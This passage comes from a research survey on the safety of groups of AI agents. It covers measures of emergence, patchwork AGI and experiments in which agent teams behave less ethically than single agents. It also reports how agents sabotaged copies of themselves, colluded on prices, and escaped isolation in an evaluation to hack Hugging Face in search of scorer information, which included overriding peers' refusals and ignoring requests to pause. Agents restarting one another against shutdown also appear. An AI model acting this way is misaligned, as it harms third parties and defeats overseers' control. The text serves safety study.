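Riedl repeated the game with four other models. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 agents found the target in 51 to 75 per cent of games, depending on the model and prompt, and showed synergy on most measures. Groups of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B found it in at most 14 per cent. Qwen3 agents often reasoned in circles when 8 had been too low and 9 too high, because they didn't conclude that the others' guesses had changed. He had to tell them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

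Riedl and Rosas want measures like these to become the standard for claims of emergence in AI. Researchers currently describe a team as more than the sum of its parts for different reasons, such as that it beat a single agent, which makes their claims hard to compare. Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. Researchers would have to report what they counted as a part, which outcome and time step they chose, how they defined redundancy, and what shuffled data they used for comparison. They would also test alternatives to several of these choices.

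These reporting rules seem worth adopting, given how much Riedl's results varied with the analysis. The definition is less useful for safety, because it is narrower than what engineers mean by an emergent property. For example, ten copies of an agent might overload an online service by all using it at once, though no copy would overload it alone. But if the copies always act together, the overload can be predicted from any one copy's behaviour, so there is no synergy.

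Riedl and Rosas also hold that clones can provide only redundant information. "Clones" here must mean agents that behave identically, because the agents in Riedl's plain groups all had the same model and instructions, and randomness in the model's output was still enough to make them differ.

### General intelligence spread over a network

A group's members may also differ in what they can do. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform any task that people routinely perform. They think it may first appear in a network of agents that have different skills and each fall short of AGI. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Most safety methods assume instead that AGI will arrive as one system, which its developer can test before release.

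The argument starts from the differences in AI agents' training, tools and supporting software. The best general model costs more than most tasks justify, so businesses have a reason to buy cheaper specialists. Shared communication protocols let these specialists find one another and pass on work. For example, a coordinator agent that needs a financial report could have agent B search for company filings, agent C extract the figures and agent D run code to analyse trends. The team can produce a report that may be beyond any one of them.

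As agents become easier to connect, a network of them can handle a wider range of tasks, perhaps eventually everything people do. This could happen gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better coordinator agent. The network might not need a coordinator if agents could buy skills from each other. People might not notice this growth, because there would be no single system to test.

The hypothesis is less certain for two reasons. Tomašev and colleagues concede that the network will stay sparse if connecting agents is expensive, and Reid and colleagues found few companies connecting them outside coding. Single models are also improving quickly, which reduces the number of tasks that require a group. The argument from cost would still apply, since a cheap specialist can be worth using even when a general model could do the job.

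Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for several signs:

- The network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, in enough different areas to count as general.
- New collaborations keep producing new kinds of ability.
- Stable subnetworks form whose members exchange a great deal of information. Tomašev and colleagues call these "intelligence cores".

A sudden jump in ability that came with growing resources and closer coordination would be the greatest concern. Finding a core may be difficult because agents can copy themselves, disappear and restart, or create helpers. A subnetwork could also keep its structure while every member changed.

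Defining what an agent can do "alone" is also hard. The coordinator might fail to write the financial report only because it lacks permission to run code. A fair comparison would give one agent all the tools and the same total time and computing power as the team. If that agent succeeded, the team's advantage would have come from access, not division of labour. An analyst should still test the agents with their real permissions, because a group that pools access can cause damage that no member could cause alone, even if its members are no cleverer together.

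### Capable services without one agent

Tomašev and colleagues cite an earlier account of distributed intelligence, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler proposed that very advanced AI could be a collection of services, each doing a limited job such as translating, designing or writing code. One of these jobs would be developing new services, so the collection could eventually cover almost any task. He calls this comprehensive AI services. He was responding to the many people who had pictured very advanced AI as a single mind pursuing a single goal.

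A help desk that sends tax questions to one service and medical questions to another can answer both kinds of question, although neither service can do so alone. Adding a thousand more services would make the help desk far more capable without giving it any aim beyond answering the next question. Drexler thinks people expect a more capable system to have further aims because they base their idea of intelligence on living minds, a theme he returned to in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025).

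An ideally rational agent acts as if it had a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and chose the option with the highest expected utility. Drexler's more formal argument is that a system made of rational agents need not act this way. Suppose three services vote on which supplier to use. One ranks the suppliers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can fit these preferences, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

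This shows that a system of services can lack a single utility function, but not that it must. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler's later review of his report, makes the stronger claim that a system of competing providers can't be modelled as one utility-maximising agent. Jørgensen and colleagues' simulated countries are a counterexample to this general claim, because under one voting rule each country acted as a single agent even though its citizens' interests conflicted. Whether competitors act as one agent depends on the rules that combine their decisions.

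Drexler doesn't claim that services are safe by default. His 2019 report lists the conditions for avoiding "emergent agent-like behavior" as a subject for further study, and the later review warns that language models can easily play a dangerous agent. He also expects competition to produce tropisms, tendencies of the whole system that resemble a plant's growth towards light. For example, if services with more users receive more computing power, the system may use more and more of it, even though no service is trying to expand.

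A tropism can look like a goal until something blocks it. If an operator capped the computing power available, growth driven by competition for users might stop at the cap, while an agent with the goal of getting more would look for a way round it. The distinction is less clear if some services can plan, because competition could favour those that find ways round the cap.

Drexler and Tomašev's team also differ over collusion. Drexler thinks developers can easily prevent it among systems that answer questions by giving them different knowledge and roles, having them compete, and adding critics that don't remember earlier encounters. Tomašev and colleagues point out that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high by observing the market, without communicating. Drexler's precautions are easier to apply inside one organisation than in an open market, where nobody can decide what the other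 agents remember.

### Integration without a common goal

Tomašev and colleagues leave open whether a highly capable network would be an agent. Its members might form group agents of the kind List and Pettit describe, as people do in companies, or they might interact like traders in a market. The network could pass every test of joint capability in either case.

Synergy doesn't settle whether agents can be analysed as one either. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If both choose at random, neither coin alone determines the winner, but the two together do. The players' choices therefore carry a full bit of synergy about the result, even though their goals are exactly opposed. Conversely, ten copies of a model could all be trying to break into the same server and score −9 because they all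 do the same thing at the same time.

Riedl's experiments support the same conclusion. All three prompts told every agent to help the group reach the target, so the stated goal stayed the same while the measures of synergy and coordination, which tracked how the agents' behaviour fitted together, changed. Rosas and colleagues also found positive scores in systems that few people would credit with goals. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, the types of moving pattern scored 0.58. They also simulated a flock of ten birds, with the flock's centre as *V*. The score was positive when the birds avoided each other moderately, and negative when they circled steadily, because each bird's position then gave a lot of information about where the centre would be.

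A dense subnetwork is similarly ambiguous, because agents with opposing goals can also interact often. On a map of transactions, the high-frequency traders in the 2010 market crash would have looked like a tightly connected core, but each was trying to get rid of its contracts at the others' expense. Two companies' lawyers can exchange messages all year because they disagree.

Synergy and joint capability can each occur without the other. A single agent that could name any total from 0 to 500 would solve Riedl's guessing game in at most nine guesses, because each answer halves the range. Groups of Gemini agents showed synergy on several measures but failed in at least a quarter of games. Riedl does not claim that teams beat single agents at this task. The help desk, by contrast, can do far more than any one of its services, but each answer comes from only one of them.

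Either kind of evidence gives an analyst good reason to test the agents together, since separate tests could miss what they do as a group. To find out whether the agents share a goal, the analyst could take away agent B's search tool while the team is writing its financial report. If agent D analyses whatever figures arrive and the coordinator writes the report without treating the gaps as a problem, each agent is only doing its own step, even though the team has an ability that its members lack. If several agents change their own work to get the missing filings another way, that is some evidence of a common aim. If only the coordinator reacts, by sending the others new instructions, the aim may belong to the coordinator alone.

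## What experiments and incidents show about groups of AI agents

Developers mostly test a model's safety by giving it work to do alone. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson finds almost no tests of groups in the reports developers publish with their models. Testing one agent can miss problems, because a team built from a well-behaved model does not always behave well. Several experiments have now compared the two, and in many of them the team behaved worse than the single agent.

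### One consultant or a whole firm

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams running on the same model across twelve jobs. The two software jobs were the sepsis program described earlier and a news recommender for a site where false stories attract the most readers. In the other ten, a client asked for a business proposal, in scenarios based on cases in which US regulators had acted against real companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending.

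A language model scored each proposal for business value and for ethics, using the principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models as the ethical standard. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. Because an AI grader might reward cautious wording, crowdworkers also rated 74 of the proposals by what would happen if the client carried them out. They didn't know whether a team or a single agent had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings averaged 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents. These ratings reflect lay opinion.

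Some of the gap comes from refusals, which get a perfect ethics score and were more common among single agents. In teams, the willing agents stopped emailing those that refused and finished the proposal without them. But when Shen and colleagues left refusals out, the gap on the original seven-point scale shrank only from 2.92 points to 2.27. Role-playing is unlikely to explain the gap, because the single agent had a list of the same roles and was told to imagine a discussion among them.

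Shen and colleagues tested 90 randomly generated teams of 3 to 16 agents and found that team structure made little difference. The choice of model mattered more. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the proposals and from 0.15 to 0.01 on sepsis, but it stayed at 0.14 on the recommender. Two GPT models showed no consistent gap. This is weak evidence that their teams are safe, because one model scored low on ethics even when working alone and the other struggled to send emails in the right format.

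Srinivasan and colleagues later compared five Claude models on the two software jobs. The table shows how many percentage points worse the team did than the same model alone.

| Model | Sepsis cases caught | False stories kept out of recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, lost the most from teamwork on the sepsis job and the least on the recommender job. Testing teams only on the recommender would therefore have led to a badly wrong prediction of how much teamwork would affect Mythos Preview on sepsis.

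### Why teams checked less

People in a group often ignore a problem that any of them would have dealt with alone, because each leaves it to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and first studied it in bystanders at emergencies.

Shen and colleagues saw something similar in their transcripts. In the consulting teams, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those doing financial projections or web searches only did their assigned tasks. Other agents ignored the emails that raised concerns and then stopped writing to the senders. On one recommender team, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method, but it approved the strategy without mentioning that the two conflicted.

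To measure how much such lapses mattered, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read every sepsis transcript and record whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, lone agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was only 4 points. This fits diffusion of responsibility well, but the researchers did not control whether agents checked the program, so other differences between the runs may have contributed. On the recommender, the same three behaviours accounted for only about a sixth of the gap between lone agents and teams, and that share could have been due to chance.

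Many obvious remedies were unreliable. Teams whose members reviewed each other's work did no better overall, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat on sepsis with the two strongest models but not with the others. Requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager did not close the gap, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system, perhaps because each coder could leave that shared duty to the others.

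The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work, and to make one coder the safety lead, who was responsible for checking the assembled program and could change any file. On the sepsis task, teams that did both performed about as well as a lone agent that had been told it was responsible for safety. On the recommender task, they came within a few points of a lone agent with every model except Opus 4.6, with which they were still 8 points behind.

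Adding a safety lead made the team more likely to test the program and repair it. Unlike the original manager, the safety lead had the tools to do both. The written requirements hardly changed how often anyone tested, but coders who had them seem to have made more cautious choices in their own modules.

The safety lead's effect came mainly through testing and repair. This is further evidence that the original team lacked a controller for the whole program, although it doesn't rule out that the team had a worse goal, which the new structure changed.

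### One agent for each user

The agents in those teams were all supposed to be doing the same job. Agents that work for different people may have less reason to cooperate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with using a single agent for everyone, in 77 scenarios where the users shared something scarce. For example, up to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs.

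The table shows results for Opus 5 and then Sonnet 5. In these groups, the agents could exchange messages.

| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Time to release software fixes | Share of the best achievable value | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic appointments | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

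In a fourth setting, groups of friends ordered food or booked lodgings, and one friend in each group had a special request. The single agent fulfilled the request about twice as often as the groups did.

Larger groups were often passive. When the number of researchers sharing the computing budget rose from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents were instead too active, cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent from those users' agents an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with this kind of interference usually had better total results, even though individual users had their jobs cancelled or cut back.

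Better communication would not have prevented all of these failures. In some clinic scenarios, the facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 agents missed such a patient, the agent handling the patient already had every relevant fact in 57 per cent of cases. Many of the agents offered a later appointment because they were reluctant to move a routine one. When Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call, success rose to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the single agent. A clear rule can therefore provide some of the coordination that a leader would. In the computing budget task, adding an agent to direct the others improved results at every group size.

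The single agent here can nearly serve as the one-agent model in Jørgensen and colleagues' causal test. If each group had been a collective agent trying to serve all its users, it should have done about as well as the single agent, but it usually didn't. This is evidence against that goal, though another goal might still fit. Nobody had told the agents to put the total result ahead of their own users.

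### Copies that fight each other

Copies of the same model can work against each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies had to translate the same program, each into a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. The copies soon noticed that something was undoing their work, assumed it was deliberate, and began sabotaging each other. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

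Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times with each of several models, for up to four hours per run. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one copy locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had won by force and then reversed its win. In several runs, the Mythos 5 copies agreed to a contest to find the fastest version, and the losers gave up their assigned language. The copy working in Rust had privately looked for a contest that seemed fair but that Rust would probably win.

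So sharing a model does not make copies one agent. The copies had the same parameters and much the same habits, but you could predict the fight only by knowing that their instructions differed. A single agent with all three instructions might have been confused about which language to use, but it would have had no reason to lock itself out of its own account. Even the truces look like deals between separate parties, at least while each copy was still bargaining for its own language.

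### Copies that fail together

Using the same model can also make agents too similar. The monoculture collapse that Reid and colleagues describe is a case of correlated failure. If three reviewers each miss a dangerous flaw one time in a hundred, all three will miss it one time in a million if their mistakes are unrelated, but one time in a hundred if they always make the same mistakes.

Real copies are somewhere in between, but they can be surprisingly alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a project to build a game, 18 independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another experiment, agents shared a queue that could handle only a limited number of jobs, and each tried to get ahead by requesting a place many times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

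Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, studied 50 GPT agents choosing between roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the alternative nearly empty, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched. Agents from two other model families shifted the same way, but less completely. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44.

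A single agent directing all 50 cars to keep journeys short would have used both roads. The agents moved together because each reasoned the same way about the same warning, which made the group less like a competent agent. Agents in Riedl's guessing game had the same problem and could get stuck when they all guessed the middle number.

Similarity can sometimes produce joint action that benefits the members. In Anthropic's pricing experiments, three to eight selling agents each tried to maximise their own profit. When they could message each other privately, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without private messages, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic counts both as collusion. A model that treats the sellers as having one owner might predict well how a lower cost would affect their prices, although it would have failed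 badly on the roads.

Anderson thinks developers underestimate the risk that many copies will turn harmful at once. A bad idea might spread from agent to agent, or many agents might meet the same harmful trigger in a shared set of files. Neither requires a secret plan or a goal that the copies had all along. He recommends that AI monitors run on a different model from the agents they monitor, preferably one from a different family.

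### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work on its own task in isolation. But many of them found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

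OpenAI also let three outside researchers examine the records for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to get correct answers by cheating, but they believed an automated scorer would also check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not check methods, so the attack could not have improved their results.

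The agents became quite organised. One that had nearly used up its computing budget passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the second agent went on to coordinate hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work from this coordinator, directly or through others. Agents specialised and developed rules for claiming a job, pausing work or vetoing a plan. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but might help the other agents. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

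OpenAI ran every agent and could have stopped them all, but it lacked feedback it could act on. One of its teams had noticed message-board activity in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff traced an alert to the board on 27 June and decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service for other reasons, which erased the board. It then restarted its evaluations, and agents soon set up a new board. OpenAI had also run the agents without many of the safeguards it uses in its products. It later found that the usual product instructions and software could reduce the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during these tests by more than a hundredfold.

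*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) discusses an earlier case in which OpenAI agents shared answers on a neglected programming wiki, making about 17,000 edits. Anderson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also found agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating across separate test runs.

### Bad company or a bad swarm

Anderson offers two overlapping explanations of the Hugging Face attack. Contact with the other agents may have made each one behave worse. Or the swarm may itself have been an agent, and one less aligned (less faithful to what its developers wanted) than its members.

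There is good evidence that peers influenced individual agents. One agent stopped because it thought it shouldn't harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. A different agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI had trained its models to take on work from other agents in some settings, and it thinks this habit carried over to settings where they were supposed to work alone.

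Most of the agents were already looking for a way to cheat when they found the board, so "led astray" may make them sound too innocent. The group gave many of them the means to cheat and perhaps an excuse. Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Agents could give several reasons: 97 cited getting information about the scorer and 89 cited getting solutions or records of earlier attempts, while only 25 mentioned an assignment and 21 mentioned helping their peers.

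The best evidence for a swarm with its own goal is that the same projects continued for days as agents came and went, and that agents hurt their own chances of success to help others. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. The self-sacrifice is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents that organised these experiments often looked for volunteers with little time left, or told volunteers that their own tasks were already lost. One agent with more to lose prepared a risky experiment but called it off after deciding that the benefit was too small to justify endangering its own result.

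Some agents also overwrote others' work or ignored requests to pause, and a few refused to take part. One vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this manipulative, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed. Simon argues that describing a range of responses is more accurate than describing a single actor. Dissent alone doesn't rule out a group agent, because List allows the members of a group agent to disagree deeply, and more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in. The mistake about the scorer doesn't rule it out either, since an agent can pursue a goal competently on the basis of a false belief.

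Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. Some of the agents that joined the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Researchers could learn more by recreating the situation in a sealed simulation and changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Expected if peers led each agent astray | Expected if the swarm was an agent |
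|---|---|---|
| Cut one agent off from the board but keep its memory | It continues to misbehave | It is more likely to return to its own task |
| Show a few agents proof that the scorer ignores methods | They stop, but others continue with their assigned work | The whole group drops its efforts to disguise cheating |
| Remove the coordinators | The projects stall or break up | Other agents take over the same projects |
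| Let an agent pass its own task by ruining a group project | It usually accepts | It usually declines |

They should also run the same agents on the same tasks without any board. If lone agents with equally large budgets attacked outside companies just as often, neither explanation would be needed for the misbehaviour, though the group could still have made the attack more effective.

The incident came close to testing one row of the table. On 12 July, the main coordinators of the attack stopped running, and activity fell sharply. This favours the first explanation only slightly, because a large share of the other agents stopped at the same time.

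On present evidence, the first explanation accounts for more of what happened. If agents have similar motives, tend to follow their peers and have a place to share discoveries, we would expect the attack to spread quickly and to be confused. A group goal is most useful for explaining the longer projects that continued after an agent handed its work to a successor. If there was a collective agent, it was more likely one of those project teams than all 1,200 agents. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. This is sensible if the first explanation is right, but it would do less about agents that already share a motive and need no instructions.

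### Members that accept correction

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Anderson reports a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents can be incorrigible even when each agent in it is corrigible.

An invented example shows one way this could happen. Two agents keep a website running, and each shuts down immediately when its operator asks. Each also has instructions to restart any part of the website's software that stops, including the other agent. If the operator stops agent A, agent B restarts it, and if she then stops B, A restarts B. Each agent would pass a shutdown test on its own, and neither is trying to resist her. To stop them, she has to shut down both at once or first change the restart rule to exempt deliberate shutdowns.

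*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) makes the narrower argument, about permission checks, that limited tests of individual agents don't guarantee that people can correct the whole system. Its model contains no shutdown action, so it doesn't bear directly on corrigibility. The paper also points out that the original definition of corrigibility required an agent to pass a shutdown on to any subsystems it had created. This requirement would help with a coordinator agent that had launched its own helpers, but not with the two website agents, because neither created the other.

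The Hugging Face incident shows how a project can continue after its members stop, even without a restart rule. The agent that started the main message board passed on its notes before its budget ran out, so the work continued after its run ended. A developer can test for this in a simulation by stopping agents one at a time, then several together, and checking whether the work stops too.

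## Choosing the unit of analysis for a given system

Before testing a group of agents, an analyst has to choose a unit of analysis, which is the agent or set of agents whose behaviour, goals and limits she will describe. It can be one agent, a few agents that work closely together, or the whole group. The evidence often fits more than one choice, so it helps to know the consequences of each possible mistake.

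### The cost of each mistake

Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses one AI agent to order medicines, one to check the orders against patients' allergies, and one to book deliveries. An analyst who treats them as a single "pharmacy agent" will find that it can read the allergy records. But she may not notice that the checking agent skips any order marked "reviewed", or that the ordering agent marks every order "reviewed" on the assumption that a check will follow. She could also miss a conflict, such as the delivery agent holding back urgent orders until it can fill a van, or a gap, such as no agent being responsible for withdrawing recalled medicines. She might then pay for a better model when she only needed to change what "reviewed" means.

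Treating a collective agent as many separate agents hides other dangers. Suppose nine agents on a company's network are jointly trying to send confidential files to an outsider. One can read the files, another can encrypt them, and a third can send email. An analyst who tests each agent alone will find that none of them can leak the files. Srinivasan and colleagues cite research in which people combined models that were each safe and used them for harmful tasks that neither could do reliably alone. If the analyst shuts down the agent that sends email, another may start posting the files on a website. A count of misbehaving agents would then suggest progress even though the leak continued. Jørgensen and colleagues call such a group a "super-agent" and warn that simpler AI systems might form one without anyone intending it.

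Neither mistake is always worse. Conflicts and gaps tend to cause trouble in ordinary use, so people have a chance to notice them while the harm is still small. A shared aim may become obvious only when someone tries to stop it. But experiments with AI teams have found many coordination failures and few good candidates for a collective agent. So it makes sense to model the members first, and to look for a collective agent as well when the possible loss is severe.

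### An order of questions

An analyst can work through the evidence in this order:

1. Which loss is at stake? The same group may need different units for different losses. If the pharmacy's only worry is running out of stock, one box for all three agents may be enough. If the worry is an allergic reaction, the analyst needs to know which agent relies on which.
2. Who can stop or change the whole group? The answer doesn't show whether the group is an agent, but it tells her who could carry out her recommendations and which experiments she can safely run. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to establish how far their own control reaches before deciding whether to deploy at all.
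3. Does a one-agent model predict the group's response to interventions better than a model of the members does? This is the best evidence on whether the group has a goal of its own.
4. Can the group do what no member can? If so, she should test the members together, even if they have no common goal.
5. Do the answers disagree? If they do, she should keep both models and take safety constraints from each.

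Choosing the unit of analysis starts with identifying the loss, because the loss determines which predictions matter. A model that predicts a team's spending perfectly is of little use to someone worried about leaks.

### A worked example

Suppose a manager agent and eight coder agents maintain a program that flags fraudulent card payments. The program catches 70 per cent of the fraud. An analyst writes a one-agent model that treats the team as a single agent trying to limit the total cost of fraud and of checking payments. She also writes a nine-agent model that describes what each member can see and do and assumes that each is trying to finish its own job. She records each model's predictions for five changes to the system, then makes the changes one at a time in a test copy. All the numbers are invented. The table shows the percentage of fraud caught, with errors in percentage points.

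| Change | Result | One-agent prediction | Error | Nine-agent prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client doubles the penalty for missed fraud | 83 | 85 | 2 | 74 | 9 |
| Checking a payment becomes cheaper | 78 | 80 | 2 | 73 | 5 |
| One coder stops working | 68 | 70 | 2 | 58 | 10 |
| Two coders receive different versions of the data format | 50 | 70 | 20 | 52 | 2 |
| The manager's messages arrive an hour late | 54 | 68 | 14 | 55 | 1 |
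| Average error | | | 8.0 | | 5.4 |

Both models beat the guess that nothing will change, which has an average error of 11.8 points. The nine-agent model has the lower average error, but the one-agent model is still worth keeping because it did better when the costs changed or a coder stopped. In those cases it was off by 2 points on average, while the nine-agent model was off by 8, slightly worse than guessing no change. When information was inconsistent or late, the one-agent model was off by 17 points and the nine-agent model by 1.5. The team seems to pursue a common aim, and even to cover for a missing coder, as long as its members have the same information.

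The overall average depends on which changes she tried. If she had tested only changes in costs, the one-agent model would have clearly outperformed the nine-agent model. She should therefore choose changes that bear on the loss she is worried about. She should also fix both models before seeing the results, because the nine-agent model has so many adjustable details that she could make it fit almost any result afterwards.

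A perfect model of the members would never do worse in this comparison than a one-agent model, since the group's behaviour follows from theirs. Jørgensen and colleagues give three reasons for using a simpler model: the members may be a black box, calculating what they will all do may take too long, or the question may be about the group, such as how one country would react to another's policy. If the one-agent model does better, it may therefore be because the analyst knows too little about the members. If she later found an instruction telling every coder to take over unfinished work, she could add it to the nine-agent model, and the one-agent model would lose some of its advantage.

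A single run of each change wouldn't be enough either, because AI agents behave differently from run to run. In their software experiments, Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each arrangement about 30 times and compared both the average results and those at the 10th percentile, where only a tenth of results were worse. Bad runs matter most when one could cause a serious loss.

### Using both models

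In the fraud example, each model leads to constraints that the other does not. The one-agent model predicts that the team will carry on when a member stops, so a shutdown must cover all nine agents and prevent any of them from restarting the work. It also predicts that the team will respond strongly to penalties, so the client should test a new penalty before introducing it. The nine-agent model leads to the requirements that all coders use the same version of the data format and that nobody releases code before receiving the manager's latest message.

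Constraints from the two models can conflict. An analyst who suspects that the members share a harmful goal may want to cut communication between them, but when she models their misunderstandings, she may conclude that they should communicate more. She could allow messages only through a channel that people monitor and can close. If no design satisfies both constraints, she has to compare the losses that each constraint is meant to prevent.

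Two models take more work than one, and together they can produce a very long list of constraints. The second model is worth the extra work only if it adds constraints that the first lacks, and for many everyday losses it won't.

### Four arrangements compared

The table applies the criteria to four arrangements: the collision-avoidance units at Überlingen, the nine-agent team that wrote the sepsis program, the trading programs in the 2010 market crash, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face, most of which appear to have been copies of one research model.

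| | Paired collision-avoidance units | Managed coding team | Competing trading programs | Copies of one model in a shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop or change the whole? | Regulators set rules for both, but each crew can ignore its own unit | The team's operator | The exchange could pause trading, but only each firm could change its program | OpenAI, though it lacked feedback it could act on |
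| Does it meet the philosophical conditions for a group agent? | Barely, because the units follow a fixed rule | Weakly, because coders tended to keep to their own modules | No sign of shared aims or records | Partly, because some projects outlasted their members |
| Does a one-agent model predict better? | It predicts opposite commands, but so does the coordination rule | No, because a single agent would probably have tested the program | No known goal helps to explain the crash | Nobody has tested this, but peer influence explains more so far |
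| Can the group do what no member can? | Yes, it can give two crews matching instructions | Not shown, since one agent could do the whole job | It moved prices further than one program would have, but gained no new skill | Probably |
| Suggested unit | One box for the choice of directions, with the crews separate | Nine agents | Separate agents in one system | Both models, with project teams as the likeliest collective agents |

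Whether copies of an agent can be analysed as one depends heavily on their instructions, and the copies in Anthropic's translation experiment would each have needed a separate model. A group can also change while it is running, as the Hugging Face agents did once they found a message board, so the analyst should repeat the questions whenever the members, their instructions or their means of communication change.

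### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible. Philosophers and lawyers call this the problem of many hands. Sometimes evidence is lacking. If three companies' agents handle an order and the customer gets the wrong medicine, nobody may know which agent changed the name, a problem that good records would solve. In other cases, everyone knows what happened, but each contribution seems too small or too reasonable to deserve much blame. In the Black Hawk shootdown, for example, so many people made mistakes that no record could show that one of them was to blame for all the deaths.

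Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a theorem about when responsibility can't be divided among individuals at all. They consider groups with a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. In their hospital example, a diagnostic system informs a treatment system, which advises a physician, whose updates go back to the diagnostic system. For each type of outcome, every member receives a share of responsibility, and the shares must meet four conditions:

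- Attributability: only members whose actions affect the outcome have a share.
- Foreseeability: a member's share can't exceed the probability that it could give to the outcome, knowing what it knew and what it did.
- Non-vacuity: at least one member's share reaches some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem also assumes that each AI agent sometimes acts as a person would want and sometimes follows its own policy, that members can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if they affect it, and that feedback around each loop dies down, so that the group settles into one stable state.

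Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest such product among the AI agents in these loops, and let *n* be the number of members in the smallest loop. They argue that, for some outcomes produced by that loop, no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. Only the loop's members affect those outcomes, so their shares can add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible when

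Λ > 1 − 1/*n*

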